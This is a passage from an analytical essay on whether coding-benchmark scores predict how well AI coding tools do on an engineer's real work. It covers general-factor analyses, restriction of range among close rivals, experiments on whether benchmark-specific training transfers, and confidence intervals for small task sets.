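Benchmark scores failed to predict success rates in the one setting where researchers tested this carefully. In METR's study, maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed SWE-bench Verified's tests, even though the patches were for the benchmark's own tasks. Nobody has published a comparable measurement for current models or for an ordinary engineer's full mix of work.

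Almost no research has measured whether a benchmark lead of two or three points predicts which tool is better at work. Meta used 132 tasks and three runs per model, and the top three models were still too close to rank. A study of real outcomes would have to be much larger to separate them.

Hua found that models that scored 5 to 18 points higher did not noticeably increase the amount of work developers merged. This is evidence against expecting a large gain on SWE-bench Pro to produce more merged pull requests. The higher-scoring models could still be better at an engineer's tasks in ways Hua could not see, such as fewer abandoned attempts or less effort per change. A better test would assign a model at random to each of an engineer's tasks, count every attempt, and have someone judge the results without knowing which model produced them. Until someone runs such a test, the case for trusting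 a large lead depends mostly on indirect evidence, such as the fact that models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others.

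## The argument that benchmarks measure a general, transferable ability

A defender of coding benchmarks can admit that the tasks look little like most engineers' work and still trust the scores. Employers sometimes give applicants reasoning tests that don't resemble the job, and these are useful if people who do well on them also tend to do well at the job. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, notes that general intelligence, which psychologists estimate from tests like these, is a strong predictor of job performance.

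A coding benchmark might work in the same way. The argument has four premises:

1. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others.
2. They do so because of a shared ability, which each benchmark partly measures.
3. An engineer's everyday tasks depend on that ability too.
4. The tools she is choosing between differ enough in that ability to outweigh their other differences.

She needs all four before she can safely choose a tool by its score.

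### Scores that rise and fall together

Epoch AI compared how benchmarks in maths, coding, reasoning and other categories rank the same models. It used rank correlation, which is 1 if two benchmarks put the models in the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.73 for all pairs of benchmarks, 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

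If scores roughly follow a bell curve, a rank correlation of 0.73 means that two benchmarks rank the same model higher in about 77% of pairs of models. The share is about 80% for benchmarks in the same category and about 75% for benchmarks in different categories. A benchmark from another category is therefore almost as good a guide to a ranking as one from the same category.

These correlations come from a small and uneven sample. Some pairs of benchmarks had as few as five models in common, and the models compared often come from very different years. Epoch AI gives the example of METR's estimates of the length of tasks that models can complete, which cover models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Almost any test would put those two models in the same order, so including both raises the correlation.

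Stronger evidence comes from testing whether scores on some benchmarks predict how models rank on others. In *Balance of Benchmarks*, Lin and Lin (2026) collected 5,371 developer-reported scores for 354 model configurations on 148 benchmarks. They left out groups of related benchmarks, estimated each model's general level from the rest, and checked whether that level predicted the models' order on the omitted ones. The rank correlation averaged 0.80 in a broad sample of models and 0.84 in a narrower sample with more scores on well-known benchmarks.

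Researchers often summarise such agreement with principal component analysis. They start with a table of scores that has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. The first component is the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model. Each later component is the weighted sum, uncorrelated with the earlier ones, that accounts for as much of the remaining variation as possible. The first component would account for all of the variation if the benchmarks measured exactly the same thing, while every component would account for a small share if they measured unrelated things.

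In the simplest case, *k* benchmarks all correlate with one another at *r*, and their scores have the same spread. The first component's share of the variance is then

(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) / *k*.

If ten benchmarks all correlate with each other at 0.73, the first principal component accounts for 76% of the variance in their standardized scores. A large first component therefore adds little evidence beyond the correlations themselves, and it doesn't explain why the benchmarks correlate.

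In the data behind Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component accounted for about half the variance. The benchmarks that contributed much to it all had positive weights of similar size, such as 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and 0.23 for SWE-bench Verified. Other researchers have found larger shares. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports almost 70%, and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), using a related method, reports 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks. Krakauer puts the typical share for people's scores on cognitive tests at 40–60%.

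A single dimension that accounts for this much of the variation is called a general factor. Epoch AI turns it into a number, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI calculates from 41 benchmarks. Each model has a capability *C*, and each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*, which reflects how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. The model's expected score is

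1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−*a*(*C* − *D*)</sup>).

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI estimates the capabilities and difficulties together, so it can compare two models that never took the same benchmark, as long as other models link them. The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from 2025, at 150.

The index has a median correlation of 0.90 with the benchmarks that Epoch AI compared, partly because it includes those benchmarks. The correlations range from 0.46 to 0.96, so a few benchmarks correlate only weakly with the general factor. Still, the first premise is well supported for models that cover a wide range of ability.

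### One shared ability or many trained ones

Epoch AI offers two explanations for the general factor. In what it calls the "deep" world, a single ability determines how well a model does at tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who raises that ability improves the model at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and developers have to work on each one. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do everything and developers train for everything at once.

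Training an AI system on one task has sometimes produced a narrow ability and sometimes a general one. AlphaGo played go better than any person and could do nothing else. Early large language models learned to predict web text and then beat specialised systems at many language tasks.

Benchmark scores look much the same whether a model has a general ability or is good only at the kinds of work its training covered. The difference matters to an engineer whose company uses its own private framework. If the ability is general, a model that does well on SWE-bench Pro should also be good with her framework. Otherwise, it will be good with it only if its training happened to cover something similar.

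Epoch AI found a suggestive pattern in the second component, although the component was only slightly larger than one would expect from random data. It has positive weights for benchmarks where a model acts as an agent, such as operating a computer, and negative weights for video understanding and very hard mathematics. A colleague of the author recognised the pattern as "Claude". Anthropic made the five models that scored highest on this component, and OpenAI made the five that scored lowest.

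A later analysis, Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026), found the same pattern in newer models, though the gap in maths may be closing. It used a separate version of the index for each field. According to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, these versions keep each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index but estimate a model's capability only from benchmarks in one field. An engineer comparing Claude with another company's model should use the software version, since the general index would probably underrate Claude for her purposes.

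Epoch AI treats the second component as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's focus on agents that write code did not make its models exceptional at advanced maths. But a strong shared ability could coexist with such specialities, just as a generally able student can have a best subject.

Krakauer makes a similar distinction between a general factor that only summarises correlations and one that causes them. The correlations may be partly due to time, since newer models are better at almost everything. Krakauer tested this on 19 models with scores on five benchmarks by removing the part of each score that the model's release date predicted. The first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%, and all the benchmarks still correlated positively, so time explains some of the general factor but far from all of it.

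Krakauer also argues that the general factor has weakened as AI companies have specialised. The first component accounted for 92% of the variance among models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 77% among models from the following six months. Each group had only seven models, so the drop may be due to chance.

Krakauer's further argument, that models trade some abilities off against others, is weaker. After removing the first component from the scores, Krakauer found mostly negative correlations in what was left, averaging −0.24, and interpreted them as trade-offs. But the first component weighted the five benchmarks almost equally, and removing such a component makes each model's remaining values add up to roughly zero. Those values would correlate at about −0.25 on average even if there were no trade-offs.

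*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025), an Oxford master's thesis, looks at model size instead of time. It uses a public leaderboard's results for open models on 19 sets of reasoning tasks. The average correlation between the sets was 0.64, but it fell to 0.48 when Kearns controlled for each model's number of parameters (the values adjusted during training). Kearns concludes that the dominant factor is partly a proxy for size.

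Kearns then fitted a statistical model that included size and replaced the usual straight line between ability and score with an S-shaped curve. In this model, two factors accounted for 41% and 36% of the shared variance, where one had previously accounted for 72%. The curve seems to have caused this change, because a version with the curve but without size gave almost the same split, 41% and 37%. The number of abilities researchers find therefore depends partly on how they assume ability relates to scores.

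A link with size also does not rule out a shared ability, since larger models may do better on all 19 sets because size raises a general ability that every set requires. Kearns's result is stronger evidence against treating the factor as something like human intelligence than against expecting it to carry over to new tasks.

Separating Epoch AI's two explanations requires changing how well models are prepared for a test. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) did this with 61 open models and 24 benchmarks in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. Before testing a model on a benchmark, they briefly trained it further on that benchmark's practice questions. This equal preparation should bring the rankings closer together if benchmarks disagree because some models happened to be better prepared for some tests. If models instead have many unrelated abilities, the rankings should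 still disagree.

The rankings moved much closer together:

| Measure | Without extra training | With equal extra training |
|---|---|---|
| Average agreement between rankings (Kendall's tau) | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Pairs of models in the same order | about 76% | about 88% |
| First component's share of variance | 70% | 86% |

Kendall's tau is the share of pairs of items that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

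Another result counts against the possibility that the extra training itself made the models more alike. Zhang and colleagues measured how well each model predicted new text written after the models' release. Among models not yet trained to follow instructions, the rankings on this measure before the extra training closely matched the benchmark rankings after it (tau 0.78). Much of the final order must therefore have existed already. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports a similar effect on two maths benchmarks, using a method that needs only one practice question.

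This is the best evidence that a shared ability exists, but it also shows why an ordinary score measures that ability imperfectly. An engineer uses a model as its developer released it, with whatever preparation it has had, so the agreement of 0.52 fits her situation better than 0.76 does. Without the extra training, even the two maths benchmarks agreed at only 0.55.

The result may also not extend to today's coding agents, because the models tested had at most 14 billion parameters, which is small, and most of the benchmarks were multiple-choice. The second premise is probably partly true, with a shared ability explaining some of the agreement between benchmarks and uneven preparation explaining much of the disagreement. An engineer can't tell from a high score alone how much of it comes from ability and how much from preparation.

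### From benchmarks to everyday work

Even a real shared ability might matter less in an engineer's job than on benchmarks. The ADeLe Team, whose members developed a rival way of evaluating AI, point out that these statistical methods can find an ability only if the tested models differ in it. If all or none of the models have an ability, it does not affect the differences between their scores and so does not appear as a component.

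For instance, if no current model reliably asks an engineer what she means when her request is ambiguous, the general factor would not reflect this skill, however important it was to her. A new model that learned it might be far more useful to her than its index suggests.

The choice of benchmarks also matters. The ADeLe Team notes that one group of researchers found three factors in language models' scores, another found one, and Epoch AI found two, partly because they used different models and tests. The team instead defines 18 abilities in advance, rates how much of each a task requires, and uses these ratings to predict success on individual tasks.

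The forum post *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* describes the inference from a score to something useful as two steps, from the score to what the test measures and from that to what people care about. If the shared ability is the only link between a benchmark score and an engineer's results, their correlation equals the score's correlation with the ability multiplied by the ability's correlation with her results.

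A rough calculation shows how much the second step matters. If two benchmarks correlate at 0.73 only because both measure the same ability equally well, each correlates with that ability at √0.73, or about 0.85. If her results also correlate with the ability at 0.85, a benchmark will predict them as well as it predicts the other benchmark, and will put about 77% of pairs of tools in the right order for her. If her results correlate with the ability at only 0.6, the benchmark's correlation with them falls to 0.51, and it will order about 67% of pairs correctly.

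Nobody has measured that second correlation for an ordinary engineer's work. It is probably below 0.85, because her results also depend on her harness, her project's conventions and what she is willing to accept. Benchmarks resemble one another more than they resemble her job, partly because they share complete instructions and automatic grading.

One encouraging result from outside coding comes from *RehearsalBench* (2026), which tests how well models predict the effects of changes in a company. Its ranking of 12 models correlated at 0.92 with their ranking on real changes. The same five models led both rankings, and the same three came last.

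The benchmark was made for that kind of prediction, however, so its success is only weak support for a general ability. *RehearsalBench* also compares the real results with LMArena, a widely used general leaderboard on which people vote for the chatbot answer they prefer. LMArena put only 60% of 55 pairs of models in the right order, little better than guessing. Ranking the models by price did slightly better, at 67%. LMArena was therefore a poor guide to this task, though it measures what people like, which may differ from ability.

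The evidence about coding at work is thin and mixed. Cursor's three models ranked in the same order on its users' tasks as on a public benchmark, but in Hua's study, higher-scoring models did not noticeably increase the share of work that developers kept. It is hard to believe that everyday programming is unrelated to the ability that coding benchmarks share, so the third premise is probably true to some extent. How far an engineer should trust even a large lead depends on that extent, which is unknown.

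### Close rivals and restriction of range

A correlation across all models can be high even if it is almost useless for choosing among the best few. Psychologists call this problem restriction of range. Height is a great advantage in basketball, for example, but among professional players, who are nearly all tall, it is a much poorer guide to who plays best.

The size of the effect is easy to work out. Suppose a group of models has scores *x* on one benchmark and *y* on another, both scaled to a standard deviation of 1. If they correlate at *r*, then

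*y* = *rx* + *e*,

where *e* is everything about the second score that the first does not predict. Its variance is 1 − *r*². Now take only models with similar scores on the first benchmark, so that the standard deviation of *x* shrinks from 1 to *u*. The unpredictable part *e* stays the same size. The variance of *y* becomes *r*²*u*² + 1 − *r*², and the correlation becomes

*r*′ = *ru* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²).

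If the correlation across all models is 0.8 and a group of them has a quarter of the full spread, the correlation within that group is 0.2 / √0.4, or about 0.32.

| Spread of the group | Correlation within the group | Pairs in the same order on both benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| All models | 0.80 | 80% |
| Half the full spread | 0.55 | 69% |
| A quarter | 0.32 | 60% |
| A tenth | 0.13 | 54% |

The last column again assumes bell curves. The benchmarks are equally good in every row, but from one row to the next the models become more alike in the ability both benchmarks measure, while their other differences stay the same size. Models from different generations differ so much in the shared ability that most benchmarks rank them in the same order. Rivals released in the same month may hardly differ in it, so their ranking depends mainly on their specialities, their preparation and luck.

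*Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?* (Perlitz, Gera and colleagues, 2024) compared more than 40 benchmarks using results up to January 2024. Two benchmarks agreed less about a set of models with neighbouring ranks than about the same number of models chosen at random, and the difference was larger for smaller sets. Benchmarks almost never agreed on the top three models.

Lin and Lin ran a similar test on models from autumn 2026. They used scores on nine benchmarks from the testing company Artificial Analysis and ranked recent models by their average standing on eight of them. From the upper half, they took pairs of models at most three places apart and tried to predict which would do better on the ninth benchmark. Over 209 comparisons, the eight benchmarks gave the right order 71% of the time. With only four benchmarks, the figure was 69%.

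Guessing would be right half the time, so other benchmarks do give some information about close rivals. But they were wrong in almost three cases out of ten, and they were predicting another benchmark, which is probably easier than predicting results at work. The models also differed more than their ranks suggest, with a median gap of 6.5 percentage points on the ninth benchmark. A near-tie in published scores therefore doesn't show that two tools will be equally good at an engineer's work.

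Some of the disagreement between benchmarks is due to chance. Lin and Lin looked at pairs of models that had nearly perfect scores on a set of maths competitions and differed by a single correct answer. When the same models answered the same questions again, their ranking reversed in eight of 32 comparisons.

For two particular tools, the chance that the leader on one benchmark also leads on another measure is

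Φ(*rd* / √(2(1 − *r*²))),

where *d* is the size of the lead in standard deviations and Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a value. Suppose the standard deviation of SWE-bench Pro scores across models is 20 points. This is an assumption, but a plausible one for a benchmark on which the best score rose from 23% to 80% in eight months. The table gives the chance that the leader is also the better tool, first if the other measure correlates with SWE-bench Pro at 0.8 and then if it correlates at only 0.5, which may be more realistic for an engineer's own work.

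| Lead on SWE-bench Pro | Chance if the correlation is 0.8 | Chance if the correlation is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 54% | 52% |
| 10 points | 68% | 58% |
| 21.4 points (Fable 5 over GPT-5.5) | 84% | 67% |
| 40 points | 97% | 79% |

If one tool leads another by only two points, the engineer would do about as well choosing at random. Fable 5's lead is good evidence that it would be the better tool for her if her work resembles another benchmark. But if benchmark scores and performance on her work have a correlation of only 0.5, she would still have a one-in-three chance of choosing the worse tool.

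The same assumptions help explain why Fable 5's lead shrank to 1.1 points on Senior SWE-Bench. If the two benchmarks correlate at 0.8 and their scores are equally spread out, the expected lead is about 17 points, give or take 17, so 1.1 points is somewhat low but not surprising. The fourth premise therefore holds for models a generation or more apart and fails for close rivals. Between those cases is a wide range in which a lead is useful but far from decisive.

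### Which predictions the argument supports

None of this helps an engineer predict her own success rate, because benchmark scores could correlate perfectly with her results and still be far higher.

The Epoch Capabilities Index also has this problem. Epoch AI publishes curves that convert an index value into an expected score on each benchmark, but it fits each curve to results that models have already achieved on that benchmark. To draw a curve for her own work, the engineer would first have to try several models on her own tasks, and by then she would have a direct estimate of her success rate.

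The argument is stronger for the order of models than for how much they differ. As the forum post on capability notes, a score can rank models correctly even if it is only loosely related to what people care about. An engineer can reasonably use published scores to drop models that are far behind on several benchmarks, especially software ones. She might drop a model that suits her unusually well, especially if her work is unlike anything in the benchmarks. Among the leading models, the scores justify at most a slight preference, which a difference in price or a few hours of her own testing could reasonably overturn.

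A large lead is also less convincing if it came from training specifically for that kind of benchmark. The correlations come mostly from models whose developers tried to improve many abilities at once, so they may not hold for a model with narrower training. Experiments that train a model on one kind of coding task and test it on others can show how much of the gain carries over.

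## Whether training for one benchmark improves other coding work

Developers can raise a model's score on a benchmark by training it on similar tasks. For bug-fixing benchmarks, they often record a strong agent's attempts to solve GitHub issues and train another model to imitate the successful ones. One model trained this way, SWE-agent-LM-32B, scores 40.2% on SWE-bench Verified, while the model it started from scores 7.0%. An engineer who sees this gain needs to know whether the model also got better at her other work.

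### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) quotes a common version of Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ...".

*Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law. The most relevant to training is the causal one, in which two things may rise and fall together because they share a cause, so raising one directly does not raise the other. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Longer answers may tend to be better because informative answers are long, but a model that learns to write longer answers does not become more informative.

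The same can happen with benchmarks. A model's score on a benchmark can be written as *x* = *g* + *s* and its score on other coding work as *y* = *g* + *t*, where *g* is the shared ability (the general factor) and *s* and *t* are skills specific to each kind of work. If the variance across models is 0.8 for *g* and 0.2 for each of *s* and *t*, and the three are uncorrelated, then *x* and *y* correlate at 0.8.

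A developer might train one model until *x* rises by 30 points. If the training raised *g*, the model's other work also improves by 30 points. If it raised only *s*, the other work doesn't improve, and it may get worse if the training lowered *t*. We can't tell from the correlation of 0.8 which of these happened, because it describes how models differed before the training. If many developers train for the benchmark to different degrees, the correlation falls. For example, it would be 0.63 if the variance of *s* were 0.8.

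A benchmark can remain useful despite a moderate amount of training aimed at it. *On Goodhart's law* shows that the law has a very weak effect if the errors in a measure follow a bell curve. But the measure can become actively misleading among the highest scores if extreme errors are common enough, as they might be if a few models make huge gains specific to the test.

### Experiments on Django

*Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues at JetBrains, 2026) tests whether models that other teams had trained to resolve GitHub issues also improved at other coding work. The researchers built their tests from Django, which supplies 46% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, so any gains should transfer easily.

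They took 359 methods (functions that belong to a class) from one version of Django and made three tasks from each:

- **Generation:** the model sees the file without the method's body and writes the body from a description.
- **Completion:** the model sees the file up to about halfway through the method and writes the rest.
- **Repair:** the model sees a file with one broken method and the output of the failing tests, and has to find and fix the method.

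The researchers identified the tests for each method by replacing its body with a line that returns nothing and noting which of Django's own tests failed. A model's version of the method had to pass all of those tests. The researchers also gave the models 341 recent problems from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of self-contained programming puzzles.

The results for SWE-agent-LM-32B are typical:

| Test | Original model | After training | Change (points) |
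|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 7.0% | 40.2% | +33.2 |
| Generation | 64.1% | 66.6% | +2.5 |
| Completion | 60.2% | 55.2% | −5.0 |
| Repair | 47.4% | 40.1% | −7.2 |
| LiveCodeBench | 28.2% | 25.2% | −2.9 |

The loss on repair is 26 tasks, which is surprising because repair is the closest of the four to fixing bugs. The formula for tools with different scores would give the higher scorer of two ordinary models 33.2 points apart a 94% chance of also leading on another benchmark, assuming a correlation of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 20 points. This model, however, scored higher than its original on only one of the four.

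Shibaev and colleagues tested seven such models, which gives 28 comparisons outside SWE-bench. The trained model did worse in 18 and better in 10. Six of the ten improvements were in generation and ranged from 0.3 to 4.7 points. Six of the seven models got worse at repair.

The researchers then trained three copies of each of two open models, one on generation, one on completion and one on repair, using 3,180 other Django methods. All six copies improved on the task they were trained on, by 5.3 to 23.1 points. On tasks they were not trained on, scores rose in 5 cases and fell in 13. For example, training the larger model on completion raised its completion score by 14.5 points and lowered its repair score by 22.8.

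### How much the Django results prove

Formatting or parsing errors caused 47.2% of the cases in which a trained model failed a Django task that its original version had passed. The smaller SWE-agent-LM-7B often wrapped its code in tags that the grading program could not read, and its generation score fell from 52.9% to 5.9%. These errors are easier to fix than a loss of programming ability.

Two of the seven models, SWE-agent-LM-7B and OpenHands LM 32B, sometimes failed to follow the instructions. Excluding them leaves 11 losses and 9 gains, with an average change of −1.2 points. The remaining five models gained an average of 25.6 points on SWE-bench. The study is therefore much stronger evidence that this training failed to help with other tasks than that it did harm.

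Each model also attempted each task only once and was set to always pick the most likely next token. For this reason, Shibaev and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from small differences.

A more serious limitation is that the main tests used no harness, although the seven models had been trained to work as agents. In a side experiment, the researchers put some of the models into the SWE-agent harness and gave them ten steps to write each missing method. The original 32-billion-parameter model succeeded on 8.6% of the methods, and SWE-agent-LM-32B succeeded on 39.6%. In that harness, the training carried over very well to a new task.

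But the original model had scored 64.1% when it simply received the file and wrote the method, while SWE-agent-LM-32B needed a limit of 75 steps to reach 63.5% in the harness. The training seems to have taught it more about operating the harness than about writing better code, which probably also explains part of its gain on SWE-bench.

*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* reports a similar result in mathematics. Models with special training in maths scored an average of 27 points higher than their original model, but this lead almost vanished after the researchers gave every model the same short practice on the test. However, models that had learned from a much stronger model's answers kept an advantage.

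The Django study also covers only small open models, and half of the methods in its test set are at most four lines long. Leading companies train much larger models on a far wider range of work. Shibaev and colleagues accept that benchmarks can separate tiers of models, as their own tasks do. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 88.0% on generation and 78.3% on repair, far above any of the small models. The researchers warn about using benchmarks to choose between models with similar scores, especially when developers have trained one for a specific task.

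### Narrow and broad training compared in a harness

Two other studies tested issue-trained models as agents. Zhu, Gandhi and Neubig (2025), in *Training Versatile Coding Agents in Synthetic Environments*, and Xie, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid-Gym*, used the OpenHands harness and added two kinds of work: writing tests that reproduce a bug, and building a whole library from scratch. All the models in this table, from Xie and colleagues, started as Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the same original model as SWE-agent-LM-32B:

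| Training set | What it contains | Fixing issues | Writing tests | Building libraries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 7.0% | 9.0% | 8.3% |
| SWE-Gym | Issues | 20.6% | 2.8% | 9.6% |
| R2E-Gym | Issues | 34.4% | 4.4% | 11.6% |
| SWE-smith | Issues | 40.2% | 10.6% | 12.4% |
| SWE-Play | A mix, including all three kinds of work | 31.2% | 16.2% | 14.0% |
| Hybrid-Gym | Four other tasks | 32.4% | 16.9% | 13.5% |

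Training only on issues has mixed effects on other coding work, even when the model works as an agent in a harness. Training on SWE-smith, the set used for SWE-agent-LM-32B, slightly improved both of the other kinds of work, but training on the other two issue-only sets made the model worse at writing tests.

The broader training sets did better on both kinds of work that issue fixing doesn't test, and Hybrid-Gym did so without including any of the three kinds of work. One of its tasks is to find the function that matches a description and add a comment to it. Xie and colleagues varied the training to find out what carried over. When the model gave its plan in a message instead of editing a file, most of the benefit for issue fixing disappeared. Training on self-contained programming puzzles did not help much. Examples from 500 repositories worked better than the same number of examples from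 seven, and using SWE-bench's own repositories brought no advantage.

The model seems to have learned general working habits, such as searching a codebase and editing files reliably. The share of its attempts that got stuck in a loop fell from 29% to 2%. These habits are useful in almost any coding task, but today's leading models already have them, so the same training would probably help them much less.

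### Reinforcement learning on coding tasks

In most of these experiments, models learned by imitating recorded attempts. In reinforcement learning, a model makes its own attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to high rewards. Gains from reinforcement learning seem to carry over better to other coding work, though few studies compare the two methods directly.

In *SWE-RL*, Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a 70-billion-parameter Llama model only on fixing issues, rewarding patches that resembled the developer's. The model also improved at tasks it had not practised. Its score rose from 61.9% to 75.5% for predicting a program's output, and from 76.2% to 79.9% for writing short functions. A second copy, which learned by imitation from issues and general data, fell to 73.2% on short functions. Formatting affected the size of the gain on a maths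 test, where the model trained by reinforcement learning gained 10.5 points under strict rules for presenting the answer but only 2.8 under looser ones.

This may help explain why DeepSWE-Preview was the only one of the seven models in the Django study with more gains than losses. The model, which is unrelated to the DeepSWE benchmark, was trained with reinforcement learning alone. But it also started from a different model, and two of its three gains were below one point.

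The best evidence for transfer in a large, recent model comes from Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*. They trained Kimi K2.7 Code, an open model with a trillion parameters, on 1,000 changes to repositories and 700 command-line tasks. The reward was the share of requested behaviour that worked, but it dropped to zero if the model broke an existing feature. They then tested the model on six outside benchmarks:

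| Benchmark | Tasks | Before | After | Released after the training tasks were collected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | 731 | 60.1% | 64.8% | No |
| DeepSWE | 113 | 31.0% | 43.4% | Yes |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 89 | 67.4% | 82.0% | No |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | 74 | 1.4% | 12.1% | Yes |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 66 | 0.0% | 7.6% | Yes |
| SWE-Marathon | 20 | 5.0% | 25.0% | Yes |

The model improved on all six benchmarks. Nobody could have chosen the training tasks to suit the four newer ones, and two of the six used harnesses that were not part of the training. Mehta and colleagues pooled the results, counting the two overlapping versions of Terminal-Bench once, and found an average gain of 7.0 points (95% interval 3.0 to 11.0). The gains on individual benchmarks are much less certain because most come from single runs, and the 20-point gain on SWE-Marathon represents four tasks. The researchers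 work for Surge AI, which built the training tasks.

They compared the model's attempts before and after training. Before training, the model often nearly finished the job. Its median failed attempt on DeepSWE passed 86% of the tests for the requested feature. In one task with 20 requirements, it wrote two functions correctly but put them in the wrong place, and 16 of 137 tests failed. After training, it put them where the instructions said and passed every test. Checking each requirement before stopping would also help with an engineer's own requests, at least when she states her requirements.

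Even this study covers a limited range of work. The training tasks have the same two formats as SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench, and all six benchmarks check finished work automatically. But Mehta and colleagues cite an earlier result from their company that suggests wider transfer. Training on office work, with no software tasks, raised a model's SWE-bench Pro score from 20.5% to 26.3%.

Other experiments showed limits to how well training carries over. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) trained a small model to write programs that simulate bouncing objects. The model could handle new settings and combine skills it had learned separately, but it struggled when a problem needed a different kind of solution. *RLPF* (2026) rewarded a model for writing faster programs. On an unfamiliar benchmark, its programs ran only 3.9% faster, and about as many were correct as before.

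Whether training improves other coding work therefore depends on what the model practises and how. Training models only to imitate issue fixes helped little with other work, while varied tasks and rewards for complete solutions helped considerably more. None of these studies tested refactoring or questions about an existing codebase, which make up 70% of the example engineer's work.

### What a buyer should ask

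An engineer considering paying for a model because its score has risen needs to know whether it also improved on tasks its developer didn't train it for. She usually can't check this directly, because AI companies rarely publish their training tasks. A benchmark released after the model is the best substitute, since the developer can't have trained for it. Results on a different kind of work or in another harness also help, especially if the company reports losses as well as gains.

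A lead that appears on only one benchmark is suspect. Fable 5 has a large lead over GPT-5.5 on SWE-bench Pro but a much smaller one on Senior SWE-Bench, and specialised training may be one reason.

If she finds no evidence of transfer, she should count an improvement only for the kind of work the benchmark tests.

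## How much chance error a small task set carries

An engineer who doubts that a benchmark gain will carry over to her work can try the tools on some of her own tasks. Her result will depend partly on luck in which tasks she picked and how each run went. To isolate the effect of luck, suppose her tasks are a random sample of her workload and she grades every result correctly. Few real task sets are random samples, so she should expect errors at least as large as those worked out here.

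### The success rate of one tool

Suppose a tool passes 14 of her 20 tasks. Her best guess is that it would succeed on 70% of her work, but a tool with a true rate of 55% or 80% could easily get the same result. The Wilson interval, a confidence interval that works well for small samples, contains every true rate *θ* for which

|*p* − *θ*| ≤ 1.96 × √(*θ*(1 − *θ*) / *n*),

where *p* is the observed pass rate and *n* the number of tasks. The square root is how much the pass rate of a tool with true rate *θ* would typically vary from one random set of *n* tasks to another. For 14 passes in 20, the 95% interval runs from 48% to 85%, so the tool might fail on half of her work or on only one task in seven.

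Even a perfect score on 20 tasks leaves a lot of doubt, since a tool that fails 14% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing all of them (0.86<sup>20</sup> ≈ 0.05).

| Number of tasks | 95% interval if the tool passes 70% | Failure rate that still gives a 5% chance of a perfect score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% to 89% | 26% |
| 20 | 48% to 85% | 14% |
| 30 | 52% to 83% | 10% |
| 100 | 60% to 78% | 3% |
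| 300 | 65% to 75% | 1% |

Many evaluators use a simpler formula, with the observed rate *p* in place of *θ* under the square root. It relies on the central limit theorem, which says that the average of many independent results roughly follows a bell curve. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this formula for evaluations with many questions. With few questions, it can be badly wrong. If a tool passes 20 tasks out of 20, the formula gives an interval of zero width, which would mean the tool could never fail.

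Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints*, tested the formula on 80,000 simulated evaluations with 3 to 100 questions each. At 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which come from repeatedly resampling the observed results, were also too narrow. Wilson intervals and simple Bayesian ones worked well at every size. Bowyer and colleagues say these better methods are just as easy to use and no worse on large sets, but they don't claim that there is a sharp cutoff in size below which the formula fails.

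### Two tools on the same tasks

Usually the engineer wants to know which of two tools is better. Suppose tool A passes 14 of the 20 tasks and tool B passes 10. Their intervals, 48% to 85% and 30% to 70%, overlap so much that they hardly help her. She can learn more by comparing the tools on each task. Suppose both tools pass nine tasks and both fail five, while A alone passes five and B alone passes one.

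The 14 tasks on which both tools had the same outcome don't favour either one. If the tools are equally good, each of the six disagreements is as likely to favour one as the other, like a coin toss. Six tosses can come out in 64 ways, and 14 of these are at least as lopsided as five to one. The exact sign test therefore gives a *p*-value of 14/64, or 0.22. Researchers usually want a value below 0.05, which she could get from six disagreements only if all six went the same way. With twice as many tasks and the same proportions, the split would be ten to two and the *p*-value would be 0.04.

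Running both tools on the same tasks is more efficient because some tasks are hard for every tool. If each tool had its own set, one of them might get easier tasks by luck. On a shared set, this luck affects both tools and mostly cancels out of the difference. In symbols,

Var(*A* − *B*) = Var(*A*) + Var(*B*) − 2 Cov(*A*, *B*),

and the last term is zero for separate sets. In the example, the difference of 20 points has a standard error of about 11 points. With separate sets it would be 15, and she would need about 35 tasks per tool to match what she gets from 20 shared ones. Miller calls this gain in precision free, since the evaluator only has to keep the result for each task.

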